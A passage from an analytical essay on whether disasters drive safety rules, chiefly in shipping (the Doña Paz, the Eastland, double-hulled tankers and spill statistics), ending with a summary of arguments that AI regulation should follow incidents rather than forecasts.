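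The Doña Paz is harder to explain, because thousands of people died close to land. It was the deadliest peacetime shipwreck on record, with nearly three times as many deaths as the Titanic. The ferry was badly overcrowded, and the tanker's fuel cargo caught fire. Only about two dozen people on the ferry survived.

The Herald of Free Enterprise had capsized nine months earlier, killing 193 people, fewer than a twentieth as many as the Doña Paz, and it led to two sets of SOLAS amendments within about a year and a half. The law accounts for some of this difference. The Herald was crossing from Belgium to England, so SOLAS covered it, and Britain could take proposals to IMO. The Doña Paz was sailing between two Philippine ports, and SOLAS generally applies only to international voyages, so a stricter convention would not have covered ships like it. The Philippines was also a poorer country with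 less influence in shipping negotiations, and millions of its people depended on cheap ferries. IMO did adopt model rules for domestic ferries in 2022, more than thirty years later, but governments are free to ignore them.

### Why lists of disasters and rules mislead

Lists of accidents and the rules they produced tend to include the Herald and leave out the Atlantic Empress. Statisticians call this error selecting on the outcome. Suppose an industry had 50 serious accidents and 10 of them led to a new rule within three years. Such a list would show only those 10, so accidents would seem to lead reliably to rules, when only one in five did.

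The real rate is not enough on its own either. If governments also wrote a new rule in one out of every five three-year periods without an accident, accidents would have made no difference. To find out whether disasters lead to rules, a researcher has to start from all the disasters, including the forgotten ones, and compare what followed them with what happened in periods without one.

Matejova has done part of this for industrial disasters. She counts at least 38 major tanker spills, large mine leaks and nuclear disasters in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, since the start of the 20th century. Notable public protest followed only a handful of them. Her count does not give the share of disasters that changed the law, because it covers protests rather than new rules, and governments sometimes tighten standards without public pressure. But it casts doubt on whether large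 disasters usually cause the public outcry that is supposed to force governments to act.

The largest test covers natural hazards. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries that had rated their own progress in reducing disaster risk under a UN programme. The ratings ran from 1 to 5 and covered 22 activities, such as early warning and emergency preparedness. The researchers compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015, to see whether scores had risen more in countries that had just had an unusually bad few years for natural hazards.

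They measured "unusually bad" against each country's own history. They divided a country's average yearly deaths from floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards in 2007–2011 by its average over the previous decades, so a figure above 1 meant the recent period was worse than normal. They did the same for economic losses, people affected and the number of events, and repeated the calculation with baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

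They found essentially no relationship. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and the result held across income levels and types of hazard with few exceptions. Most of the countries reported some improvement, but those with worse disasters than usual did not improve more than the others. Chile and Japan, which are at the same income level, both suffered economic losses several times their long-term average. Chile raised its score by 0.85, the second-largest rise in the study, while Japan's did not change.

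A disaster might even hold reform back. A government that has to rebuild roads and houses has less money and attention for prevention, and officials facing criticism may defend the existing system rather than admit that it failed. Nohrstedt and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they cannot tell from their data whether either occurred.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that disasters generally produce better policy, but it is not decisive for ships and industrial plants. Japan's score of zero covers the years in which the country overhauled its nuclear regulation after Fukushima, so the scores can miss large changes. The average change in the five policy areas was also only 0.15 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale, which leaves little variation for disasters to explain. Rules may also be easier to write after an industrial accident than after a flood, because there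 is usually a company to blame and a specific piece of equipment to ban or require.

DeLeo and colleagues point out that counting new rules does not show whether anyone learned from a disaster, since many laws passed afterwards only send more money to existing programmes. School shootings in the United States regularly take over the political agenda but seldom change policy, because both sides use the attention to press views they already held.

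### Five conditions for an international agreement

For shipping, the harder step is often getting many governments to agree. One survey of well-known crises, written with AI in mind, found that an international agreement was more likely if five conditions were already in place: an established body had the expertise to draft a treaty and the standing to call governments together, the cause of the harm was clear, the harm crossed borders, the main governments' interests aligned, and a workable solution was ready.

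Three of its cases show how the conditions apply.

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ozone layer, 1985–1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the UN Environment Programme |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes, worldwide |
| Political alignment | Little demand for a treaty | Yes, on warning and assistance | Yes, once industry changed sides |
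| Ready solution | Yes, at home | Yes | Yes |
| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |

Chernobyl met all five. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so even during the Cold War it shared a forum with the countries that had received the fallout, and all of them accepted it. The fallout in Sweden could be traced to one reactor. The Soviet leadership had recently promised more openness, and it gave the IAEA a full account in August 1986. Drafting was quick partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on emergency assistance and on reporting cross-border releases. The conventions turned these guidelines, which governments had already seen, into duties.

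Three Mile Island caused no harm across borders. Other governments asked for the American reports and some sent observers, but the accident exposed failings that the United States could correct by itself.

The ozone case took much longer, and most of the work came before the discovery that caused alarm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies lobbied against controls for a decade, although the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

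This discovery made the problem urgent at a time when several obstacles were disappearing. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had begun to develop substitutes that it could sell at a profit, so a worldwide limit on the old chemicals would create a market for the new ones. President Reagan's administration, which generally disliked regulation, came to support a strong treaty, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, worked out compromises among the delegations, which signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

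The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty, which gave them a reason to join. Governments tightened the limits at later meetings as substitutes improved. Every country has now ratified the protocol, and the use of ozone-depleting chemicals is about 98 per cent below its 1990 level. Starting with a modest rule and strengthening it over time can improve safety without a new accident to prompt each change.

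The ozone case also shows that the conditions need not be fully met. When governments signed the protocol, scientists were still flying research aircraft over Antarctica to establish what had caused the hole, so the cause was not yet as clear as it had been at Chernobyl. The delegates acted on a theory that most of them found convincing.

The double-hull rule raises a further doubt, because other countries adopted it due to the size of the American market, rather than the shared harm that is supposed to produce agreement. The COVID-19 pandemic met some of the conditions but not others, since governments disagreed bitterly about where the virus came from. They still adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025, although it took more than three years to negotiate, doesn't include the United States and has no enforcement powers. Five conditions can be present or absent in 32 combinations, so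 nobody can tell from a handful of cases which are essential.

The list is more useful as a guide to preparation. Nobody can choose whether a disaster crosses a border or has an obvious cause, but governments can build an institution and draft a solution beforehand. Both were already in place when Chernobyl and the ozone negotiations became urgent.

### Rules that came before the harm

Whether disasters are *necessary* is a separate question, and answering it means starting from the rules and looking back at what led to them. Disasters are not strictly necessary, because some safety rules have been made without one. Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer after scientists measured damage to it, when nobody could have named a person the damage had killed. Several other agreements also came before the harm they were meant to prevent, though most of them followed a scare.

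Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste on the continent, and lets each party inspect the others' stations. No disaster had occurred, but there was friction over territory. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 Argentine personnel fired over the heads of a British party that was trying to land at Hope Bay. The countries gave up little by signing. The treaty froze the territorial dispute without requiring claimants to drop their claims, and no country had a serious military use for the continent.

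The part of the Antarctic system that closed off a possible source of income, the ban on mining, did follow an accident. Mining there might one day have been worth a great deal. In 1988 governments agreed on a convention that would have regulated it, and in 1991 they replaced that convention with a ban. In between, an Argentine supply ship, the Bahía Paraíso, ran aground near an American research station and leaked diesel fuel, and the Exxon Valdez spill followed two months later. Australia and France were the first to turn against the convention, for several reasons, but the two spills probably made their case easier.

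The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon, and to claim territory there. The scare that preceded this treaty is easier to identify. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. The blast put out street lights in Hawaii, and the radiation it left behind disabled several satellites. The Cuban missile crisis came three months later. By the end of 1963 the two superpowers had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in space, and the UN General Assembly had called on all states not to station them there. The treaty made these commitments more permanent. It still allows what the superpowers cared about most, which was military satellites and ground-launched missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets.

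In October 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several armies had been developing such lasers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, but no army was known to have used them on any scale. The Red Cross had held expert meetings on the subject since 1989 and argued that deliberately blinding soldiers was needlessly cruel. This is the closest of these treaties to a rule based on foresight alone. But the ban is narrow, and few commanders thought they needed the weapons it covers. Armies may still use lasers to measure the distance to a target, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if these sometimes damage a person's eyes.

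In May 2026 IMO adopted a safety code for cargo ships that can operate with little or no human crew, including ships controlled by AI, and no wreck or collision seems to have prompted it. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code followed nearly a decade of negotiation, legal work and trials at sea, and only a limited number of such ships exist so far. U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) traces the code to reviews that three IMO committees began in 2018 to see how existing conventions would apply to ships without crews.

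The code mostly sets goals rather than technical specifications. A remotely controlled or autonomous ship must be as safe and secure as a conventional one, and its owner must deal with matters such as navigation, fire, cyberattacks and search and rescue. A human master is responsible for the ship at all times but need not be on board. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that the code also covers crewed ships whose systems can run them without human help.

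But the code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is voluntary. IMO plans a trial period in which governments apply it and report what they learn. The Maritime Safety Committee is due to set up a working group to design the trial at its next meeting, scheduled for 14 to 18 December in IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and to bring it into force in January 2032, fourteen years after the reviews began. Until then, no government has to follow the code, and a serious accident with an autonomous ship could easily change both its schedule and its content.

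| Rule | Earlier scare | What states gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Armed friction between rival claimants | Military use of the continent | Territorial claims and research stations |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear test in space and the Cuban missile crisis | Nuclear weapons in orbit, claims to the Moon | Ballistic missiles and military satellites |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Weapons in development, but no known use on any scale | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Lasers for aiming, guidance and disabling sensors |
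| Code for autonomous ships, 2026 | None apparent | Nothing so far | The choice of whether to apply the code |

In each of these cases, states agreed early, when they had little to lose because they had not yet built the weapon, had little use for it, or could still ignore the rule. Delay would have made agreement harder, because armies and companies defend technologies they have invested in.

IMO's current attempt to cut greenhouse gases from ships shows how rules can stall when their cost is high. In April 2025, IMO approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework" that would have set a worldwide standard for marine fuel and put a price on emissions. That October, governments postponed its adoption for a year. Another meeting ended without a vote on 4 December 2026 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The United States and Saudi Arabia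 are among the countries opposing a compulsory carbon price, while the European Union and some Pacific island countries support one. Governments will now negotiate a new text, which would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

This is only partly a pre-emptive rule, because the climate is already changing. But the harm is gradual and comes from many sources, so no single event can prompt action the way the Exxon Valdez spill led to rules on double hulls. An institution exists, a solution was ready and the cause is well understood, but political alignment is missing. IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision without it could make the rules harder to carry out later.

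The sample of pre-emptive treaties has the same flaw as the lists of accidents, because it leaves out treaties that governments considered but never signed. It refutes the claim that rules require a disaster, but it can't show how often attempts to regulate before a disaster succeed. It also doesn't rule out the narrower claim that governments seldom accept an expensive limit until something has frightened them. The ozone treaty is the best evidence against that claim, but governments adopted it after the largest producer had found a way to profit from it.

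## Whether rules written after a disaster make ships safer

Governments rarely measure what a safety rule achieved. Tankers are the main exception, because the tanker owners' pollution federation has counted oil spills since 1970. For other ships, people debating whether the rules work have mostly had to rely on accident reports, and several researchers who study those reports think regulators draw the wrong lessons from them.

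### Better ships or better crews

In *Maritime Safety*, a critique of the rules that followed the disasters of the 1980s and 1990s, Psaraftis (2002) complains mainly that regulators tend to respond to an accident by changing the design of ships, even when people caused it. Regulators required double hulls on tankers after the Exxon Valdez, and wanted ferries that could survive flooding after the Herald of Free Enterprise and the Estonia. But investigators traced all three accidents at least partly to what the captain or crew had done.

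Psaraftis calls measures that help a ship survive an accident "passive" safety, and those that make an accident less likely "active" safety. He thinks regulators neglect the active kind. An airline pilot must obey air traffic controllers, for instance, while a ship's captain is largely free to choose a course, even in crowded waters. In 1993 the NTSB proposed a zero alcohol limit on duty and random tests for all transport workers, but the government had not accepted either proposal when Psaraftis wrote. He also worries that building ships to withstand reckless handling may encourage it.

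Psaraftis's best example of active safety comes from Greece. In 1966 a truck broke loose on the ferry Heraklion and forced open a side door, and at least 264 people died when the ship sank. Greece then banned ferries from sailing when the wind exceeded a set force. Psaraftis says the ban virtually eliminated accidents caused by bad weather in Greek passenger shipping. The Express Samina sank in 2000 in winds below the limit, killing 81 people. Because the ban was also a response to a disaster, the example is an argument against habitually redesigning ships after accidents, not against learning from them. Psaraftis accepts this and says that ignoring a catastrophe would be a major mistake.

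Post-disaster rules have also dealt with conduct more often than he suggests. The 1914 convention required boat drills, OPA 90 covered drinking and crew numbers, and the capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise led to audited safety management. It is also reasonable to protect people from mistakes that somebody will eventually make, as seat belts do. A regulator choosing between a second hull and a better-rested crew needs to know how much harm each would prevent and at what cost.

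Psaraftis's second complaint, that nobody had made such comparisons, is harder to answer. He knew of no cost-benefit analysis that preceded either OPA 90 or the EU's first set of measures after the Erika. Maritime safety policies had also never set a clear target, such as a tenfold cut in collisions within five years, so nobody could say whether a policy had succeeded. He was wrong to write that no estimate of the cost of double hulls existed, because the National Research Council had published one in 1998, but that was eight years after Congress passed OPA 90.

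In *Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution*, Knapp and Franses (2009) later tested whether the monthly rate of ship accidents changed when each of the main conventions or their amendments took effect. They used data on 50,367 accidents from 1977 to 2007 and controlled for the season, the ships' average age and size, shipping companies' earnings and the start of port inspections.

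The results were mixed. The safety management code adopted after the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster was followed by fewer accidents at every level of seriousness, which supports Psaraftis's emphasis on people. However, the improvement appeared among bulk carriers (ships that carry loose cargo such as ore) and general cargo ships but not among passenger ships like the Herald. Most other SOLAS amendments had no clear effect on accidents for all ships combined. The method can't separate the effect of a rule from the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time, so it gives only weak evidence about any single rule.

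### The Costa Concordia and the Titanic

The cruise ship Costa Concordia hit rocks off the Italian island of Giglio in January 2012, three months before the centenary of the Titanic's sinking. The captain had left the planned route to pass close to the shore. Thirty-two of the roughly 4,200 people aboard died.

Schröder-Hinrichs, Hollnagel and Baldauf (2012), in *From Titanic to Costa Concordia*, compared the two ships and found many of the same human and organisational failures. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *From Titanic to Costa Concordia*, these included:

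- a departure from the planned route that the crew treated as routine
- too much confidence in a modern ship
- a chain of command that discouraged junior officers from challenging the captain
- an evacuation that fell apart once events went beyond the emergency plan

The researchers mainly blame the way investigators work. Investigators who look for a technical fault will recommend a technical rule. The rule deals with the most visible feature of the last accident, but the combination of pressures and habits behind it remains to cause another. *The 'Titanic Syndrome'* (2012), another study of the Costa Concordia, similarly found that no single cause dominated, and that distraction on the bridge and a reluctance to believe that anything was seriously wrong delayed the evacuation.

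Comparing two famous wrecks can show that a pattern recurs, but not how common it is. The two wrecks also differ in some respects, since Lord Mersey blamed the Titanic's collision on the ship's speed, not on a detour.

About two thirds of the people on the Titanic died, compared with fewer than one in a hundred on the Costa Concordia. Much of the difference was luck, because the Costa Concordia came to rest beside an island while the Titanic sank in mid-ocean. But even if Schröder-Hinrichs and colleagues are right that a century of rules left the causes of accidents largely untouched, the rules could still have made accidents less deadly.

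### The Eastland

A rule written after one disaster might also help cause another. On 24 July 1915 the Eastland, a Great Lakes excursion steamer, rolled over beside its dock in the Chicago River with about 2,500 passengers aboard, and 844 people died. Three weeks earlier, its owners had put more lifeboats and rafts on the top deck.

Whether changes to the Eastland were to blame for its capsizing depends on how they affected its stability. When a ship leans, the water pushes up harder on the low side and tends to roll it back. Engineers measure this tendency by the metacentric height, the distance from the ship's centre of gravity up to the metacentre, which is the point through which the water's push acts when the ship leans slightly. Adding weight high in the ship raises the centre of gravity and shortens this distance. If it falls to zero, the ship no longer rights itself. The historian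 George Hilton wrote that a ship like the Eastland would normally have had a metacentric height of two to four feet when fully loaded. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania*, changes to the ship had cut it to four inches.

The Eastland had been unstable long before the Titanic sank. Christensen (2015), a retired Coast Guard captain, explains in *Remembering The Eastland* that the builders calculated its metacentric height, a measure of stability, then apparently took 60 feet off the design and added a deck. Nobody tested the finished ship. It relied on water in ballast tanks to stay upright, but the tanks had no gauges, so the engineers estimated how full they were from how long the pumps had been running. In July 1904 the ship nearly capsized with 3,000 people aboard, and two years later it leaned heavily with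 2,530 aboard.

In response to the sinking of the Titanic, the US Steamboat Inspection Service began in April 1912 to set lifeboat requirements by the number of passengers instead of tonnage. This cut the Eastland's licence from 2,200 passengers to 2,000 for the 1913 season. Congress went further with the Seamen's Act, which President Wilson signed in March 1915. A. A. Schantz, an executive of another Great Lakes company, had warned senators in December 1913 that the extra boats would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause one to capsize.

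The new act was not due to take effect until November 1915, but the Eastland's owners wanted to carry more people that summer. In early July they added three lifeboats and six rafts, weighing 10 to 14 tons in all, and an inspector raised the limit to 2,500 passengers. The ship had started with six lifeboats and now carried 11, along with 37 rafts.

Hilton (1995) concluded in *'Eastland'* that the safety measures taken after the Titanic had made a badly designed ship top-heavy. Lochbaum, in *What is the "Eastland Phenomena"?*, uses the ship's name for any well-meant precaution that makes things more dangerous, and thinks the Eastland very likely would not have capsized if the Titanic had not sunk. There is some support for this in the account of Ted Wachholz of the Eastland Disaster Historical Society, who told WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, that the ship had carried the same company's picnic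 without trouble the previous season, in 1914.

Others put more of the blame on the owners. The Shipyard Blog's *Did the Titanic Help Sink the Eastland?* treats the lifeboats as the final trigger for a ship that was likely to capsize sooner or later. Michael McCarthy, who wrote a book on the disaster, says in *Chicago's Deadliest Day 100 Years Ago* that the owners knew the ship needed repairs to make it stable but planned to delay them until the end of the season because of the cost. That spring, the owners had also laid between 30 and 60 tons of concrete on two lower decks to strengthen rotting wood.

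The concrete weighed several times as much as the new boats and rafts, but it didn't necessarily do more harm, because a weight's effect on stability also depends on how far it is above the ship's centre of gravity. If the top deck was four times as far above that point as the concrete was, 14 tons of boats there would have had the same effect as 56 tons of concrete.

The extra passengers probably mattered more than either comparison suggests. The new licence allowed 500 more people, who at 140 pounds each would have weighed 35 tons, about three times as much as the boats and rafts that the owners added to get it. Many of them would have stood on the upper decks. The boats may therefore have done more harm by allowing a bigger crowd than by their own weight.

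In *The Eastland* (1935), the Seventh Circuit upheld findings that the ship was seaworthy and that its engineer had mishandled the ballast tanks. These findings are weaker evidence than they look. The judges did not re-examine the engineering, because they had to accept the lower court's findings if any substantial evidence supported them. The findings also limited the owners' liability to the value of the wreck. The engineer had died by then, and Hilton considered him a convenient person to blame.

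The sounder criticism of the lifeboat rules is that they added weight to ships without requiring anyone to check that the ships could carry it. The Steamboat Inspection Service had no power to order stability tests. Its supervisor in Cleveland told the commerce secretary that his staff could not have calculated the metacentric heights of the ships in his district, although he thought the government should calculate them.

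Regulators then began to fill the gap in the earlier rules. Within two weeks, Chicago required stability tests on large passenger steamers. In the first test, workers piled 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each on the upper decks of the Christopher Columbus and moved them to one side. The ship leaned 12 degrees, which the experts aboard judged safe. In 1917 Congress gave senior inspectors control over increases in passenger numbers. A requirement that naval architects approve designs took many years longer, according to Christensen, but all the inquiry's recommendations eventually became law.

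### American spills in the early 1990s

Tankers offer a better test than the Eastland, because researchers can compare many ships with and without the new equipment. The first results seemed encouraging. Between 1991 and 1995, ships spilled less oil in American waters than in earlier five-year periods, and no tanker or barge spill exceeded a million gallons.

But the National Research Council concluded that OPA 90's double-hull rule could not have caused this. The law did not force any single-hulled tanker out of service until 1995, and few of the world's tankers had double hulls by then.

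The council credited several other changes, including OPA 90's liability rules and better inspections by ports, oil companies and classification societies (private bodies that certify a ship's condition). If that is right, the law passed after the Exxon Valdez spill did reduce spills in its first years, but through its liability rules rather than its double-hull requirement.

The council also found serious faults in some of the new ships. To avoid building a lengthwise wall through the cargo tanks, some builders had designed double-hulled tankers with tanks that ran the full width between the inner sides. On average, these ships would spill about twice as much oil in an accident as double-hulled tankers with the wall, and in the worst accidents they would perform worse than older single-hulled tankers. More than half of the double-hulled tankers below 160,000 deadweight tons had this layout.

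Wide tanks can also make a ship unstable. When a ship with a part-filled tank leans, the liquid runs to the low side and makes the ship lean further. This effect increases with the cube of the tank's width. A wall down the middle creates two tanks, each with one eighth of the original effect, so the total falls to a quarter. The council examined 19 double-hull designs and found that four, all with full-width tanks, could become unstable while loading or unloading. Several double-hulled tankers had already become unstable this way at terminals.

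These designs met every rule then in force, because regulators were still using guidelines written for single-hulled ships. As with the Eastland, a rule that addressed one danger had changed the ship's stability in a way regulators had not prepared for. This time they responded more quickly, before a major disaster. IMO was already drafting a stability rule for new tankers when the council reported.

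### How much oil a double hull keeps in

By the 2000s, single-hulled and double-hulled tankers were both having enough accidents for researchers to compare them. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, studied individual accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008. They found that, compared with single hulls, double hulls reduced the average spill size by 62 per cent for tankers and 20 per cent for tank barges.

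They used a tobit regression, a method for quantities that cannot fall below zero. A ship that barely avoids a spill and one that was never close to spilling both have a recorded spill of zero, although the first accident was more dangerous. The method assumes that each accident has an underlying severity and that oil spills only when this severity passes a threshold. It then estimates how much the type of hull changes the severity when other recorded circumstances are the same. *Determinants of vessel accident bunker spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011), a companion study of fuel spills from other ships, included visibility, the type of accident and what the ship was doing at the time among these circumstances.

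A regression like this can overstate or understate the benefit of double hulls. Double-hulled ships were generally newer, and if they also had better equipment or crews, those may account for some of the benefit. But a double hull sometimes prevents a spill altogether, and an accident without pollution is less likely to appear in pollution records. The average also provides little evidence about the rarest and largest spills, because a single country seldom has one in any eight-year period.

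The study measures how much oil escapes in an accident, so it does not show whether double hulls reduced the total amount of oil that ships spilled. A second hull does not prevent spills that happen while crews are transferring oil, for example through hoses at a terminal. *Post OPA-90 vessel oil spill differentials* (Jin, Kite-Powell and Talley, 2004) found that such spills accounted for 47.5 per cent of the oil that vessels spilled into American waters in 1991–1995.

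Barges accounted for about half of the oil spilled from vessels in American waters in the early 1990s, and tankers for about a tenth, according to the National Research Council. The double hull therefore seems to have worked best on tankers, which were spilling less oil than barges.

Knapp and Franses found fewer very serious tanker accidents worldwide (those involving deaths, the loss of the ship or severe pollution) after each of four MARPOL amendments on double hulls, but no significant change after OPA 90. However, the amount of oil spilled did not fall significantly when any of the amendments took effect. The first amendment applied to new ships years before it forced old ones to change, so any immediate improvement must have had another cause. Later amendments may have helped partly by sending old, corroded ships to the scrapyard.

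### Tanker spills since 1970

The longest record comes from ITOPF, the tanker owners' federation. The table uses its yearly figures for spills of at least seven tonnes, from *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026), alongside the share of tankers with double hulls.

| Period | Spills per year | Tonnes spilled per year | Double hulls in the world fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 78.8 | 319,500 | Few |
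| 1980s | 45.4 | 117,500 | 4 per cent by 1990 |
| 1990s | 35.8 | 113,400 | 10 per cent in 1994 |
| 2000s | 18.1 | 19,600 | 51 per cent at the end of 2002 |
| 2010s | 6.3 | 16,400 | Nearly all by the end |
| 2020–2025 | 7.2 | 7,000 | Nearly all |

Much of the improvement came before double hulls were common. Between the 1970s and the 2010s, the average amount of oil spilled each year fell by about 303,000 tonnes. Two thirds of that fall had happened by the 1980s, when hardly any tankers had double hulls. The average number of spills each year fell by 72.5 over the same period, and 59 per cent of that fall (43 spills a year) had happened by the 1990s.

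The amount spilled also fell within the 1990s, from 929,000 tonnes in the first half to 205,000 in the second, while most tankers still had single hulls throughout the decade. One ship, the ABT Summer, accounts for 260,000 tonnes of the first figure, but the fall is large even without it.

Double hulls look more effective when the decline in spills is measured in percentages. The number of spills fell by 55 per cent between the 1970s and the 1990s, then by 82 per cent between the 1990s and the 2010s, as double hulls replaced single ones. The amount spilled fell by 65 per cent and then 86 per cent over the same periods. If each new safety measure prevents a certain share of the remaining spills, percentages are the fairer measure, and progress sped up in the double-hull years.

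Changes in the causes of spills fit this. Groundings, the accidents in which a second hull should help most, caused 30 per cent of spills in the 1970s but have caused only 8 per cent since 2010. But satellite navigation and electronic charts, which help ships avoid running aground, also spread during those years. Structural failure also caused a smaller share of spills after the 1990s, perhaps because owners had scrapped many of the oldest ships.

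Disasters may still have contributed to the earlier decline. The Torrey Canyon spill led to MARPOL, and the Amoco Cadiz spill led to European port inspections, which began in 1982. Oil shipments also fell during the recession of the early 1980s, which would have reduced spills even without new rules. Shipments have grown since then while spills have continued to fall, so reduced trade cannot explain the later improvement.

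A few very large accidents account for much of the oil that tankers spill. In 2018 the Sanchi, a double-hulled tanker, collided with another ship off China, burned and sank with 113,000 tonnes of oil. It was the largest tanker spill since 1991 and made up about 70 per cent of the amount tankers spilled worldwide in the 2010s. Recent totals therefore depend heavily on whether one such accident happened. The number of spills is steadier, but it has stopped falling. Tankers had six spills of more than 700 tonnes in 2024, the most in any year since 1997.

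The series also has gaps. ITOPF leaves out spills caused by acts of war, and warns that some of its information may be incomplete or inaccurate. Our World in Data's *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s* (2026) notes that ITOPF represents most of the world's tanker owners, and that its figures exclude pipelines, offshore platforms and fuel spilled by other kinds of ship. Reporting of smaller spills has improved over the decades, though, so their number may have fallen further than recorded.

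### What double hulls cost

The National Research Council estimated that a double-hulled tanker cost 9 to 17 per cent more to build than a single-hulled one, and 5 to 13 per cent more to operate and maintain. Replacing the world's roughly 3,000 single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than replacing them with new single-hulled tankers and running those for as long.

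The cost per barrel of oil carried is small. Tankers then moved about 1.7 billion tons a year, or 34 billion tons over 20 years. At about 7.3 barrels to a ton, that is 248 billion barrels, so $30 billion comes to about 12 cents a barrel. The council's figure was about 10 cents, which it put at a tenth of the cost of transport. Transport was itself 5 to 10 per cent of the price of delivered oil, so double hulls added between half a per cent and one per cent to that price.

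The rule costs little per barrel, but whether it was worth having depends on how much oil it kept out of the sea, which nobody knows. Double hulls add $1.5 billion a year in costs, and annual tanker spills fell by 97,000 tonnes between the 1990s and the 2010s. By a rough calculation, keeping each tonne out of the sea cost about $15,500 if double hulls caused the whole drop, or about $46,000 if they caused a third of it.

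The Exxon Valdez clean-up cost about $50,000 per tonne spilled in 1989 alone. Double hulls would be worth their cost on either assumption if most spills were as damaging as that one. But the Exxon Valdez was among the most expensive spills in history, and oil spilled far out at sea often needs no clean-up. So the case for double hulls is strong for tankers near a vulnerable coast, but much less certain for the fleet as a whole.

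### Formal safety assessment

Regulators could make this kind of calculation before they adopt a rule. IMO's method for doing so is formal safety assessment, which weighs the risks, costs and benefits of a rule before an accident forces it. IMO developed the method partly in response to the Piper Alpha disaster, and approved guidelines for it in 2002. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* sets out five steps:

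1. List the accidents that could happen, with their causes and outcomes.
2. Estimate how likely and how harmful each one is.
3. Propose measures that would reduce the largest risks.
4. Compare the cost of each measure with the harm it would prevent.
5. Report the results to the people who will decide.

For oil tankers in the 1980s, the first two steps would have covered leaking hoses and tired officers as well as torn hulls. The third step might have added radar near Bligh Reef, larger crews and strict liability to the list of possible measures, and the fourth would have compared them with a second hull. Double hulls might still have rated well, but an assessment that also looked for new dangers could have identified the unstable tank layouts before owners ordered the ships.

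Formal safety assessment can support changes to ships as well as measures aimed at people. Psaraftis reports that leading classification societies used it to argue for double hulls on bulk carriers too. The result depends on which measures the assessors compare and how well they can estimate their effects. It is usually easier to predict how a steel plate will bend than how a crew will respond to a change in working hours.

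IMO has made only limited use of the method. Its Maritime Safety Committee agreed in December 1998 to apply it to bulk carriers, which had suffered a series of losses, so even this early use followed accidents. In July 2008 IMO also received an assessment of cruise ships, which Schröder-Hinrichs and colleagues cite in their study of the Costa Concordia. The ship ran aground three and a half years later, so having an assessment was not enough to prevent the accident.

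Psaraftis wrote in 2002 that regulators seldom used the method, particularly when they wanted to act quickly. In 2009, Knapp and Franses found that preventive action at IMO was still uncommon and that the method applied only to major changes in the rules. After a disaster, politicians are under pressure to announce something long before anyone could finish a careful study. The European Commission, for example, proposed its new tanker rules about a month after the Prestige sank. An assessment completed before the accident is more likely to influence a decision.

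Studies of the same subject have also produced inconsistent results. IMO's members agreed to set up a group of experts, when necessary, to review a study before a committee relies on it. They revised the guidelines to require assessors to report the assumptions behind their figures and the weaknesses of their data. Expert reviewers can catch a poor assumption but cannot supply missing evidence. Assessors estimate the chance of an accident largely from records of earlier accidents and near misses, so their figures are least reliable for new kinds of ship and for disasters that have never happened.

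## The case for letting AI rules follow incidents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments should not base AI policy on forecasts of catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events to base them on. They point out that these forecasts rest on personal judgment and often differ by orders of magnitude. They want governments to build resilience by acting before any harm occurs, so that society can limit the damage and recover. They oppose most limits on who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

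Their position is less passive than the "wait and see" label suggests. They want governments to require companies to report harmful events, protect whistleblowers and set up early warning systems now. But they set a much higher bar for restrictions that rest on harms nobody has yet seen. Their argument, which advocates of light regulation share in part, has four steps:

1. A rule written before anyone knows how a technology fails will probably aim at the wrong thing.
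2. Such a rule also delays benefits and favours the companies that already lead the market.
3. Most AI failures will be small enough to repair.
4. Each of these failures shows what needs fixing, so a rule written afterwards fits the problem better.

### Rules that miss their target

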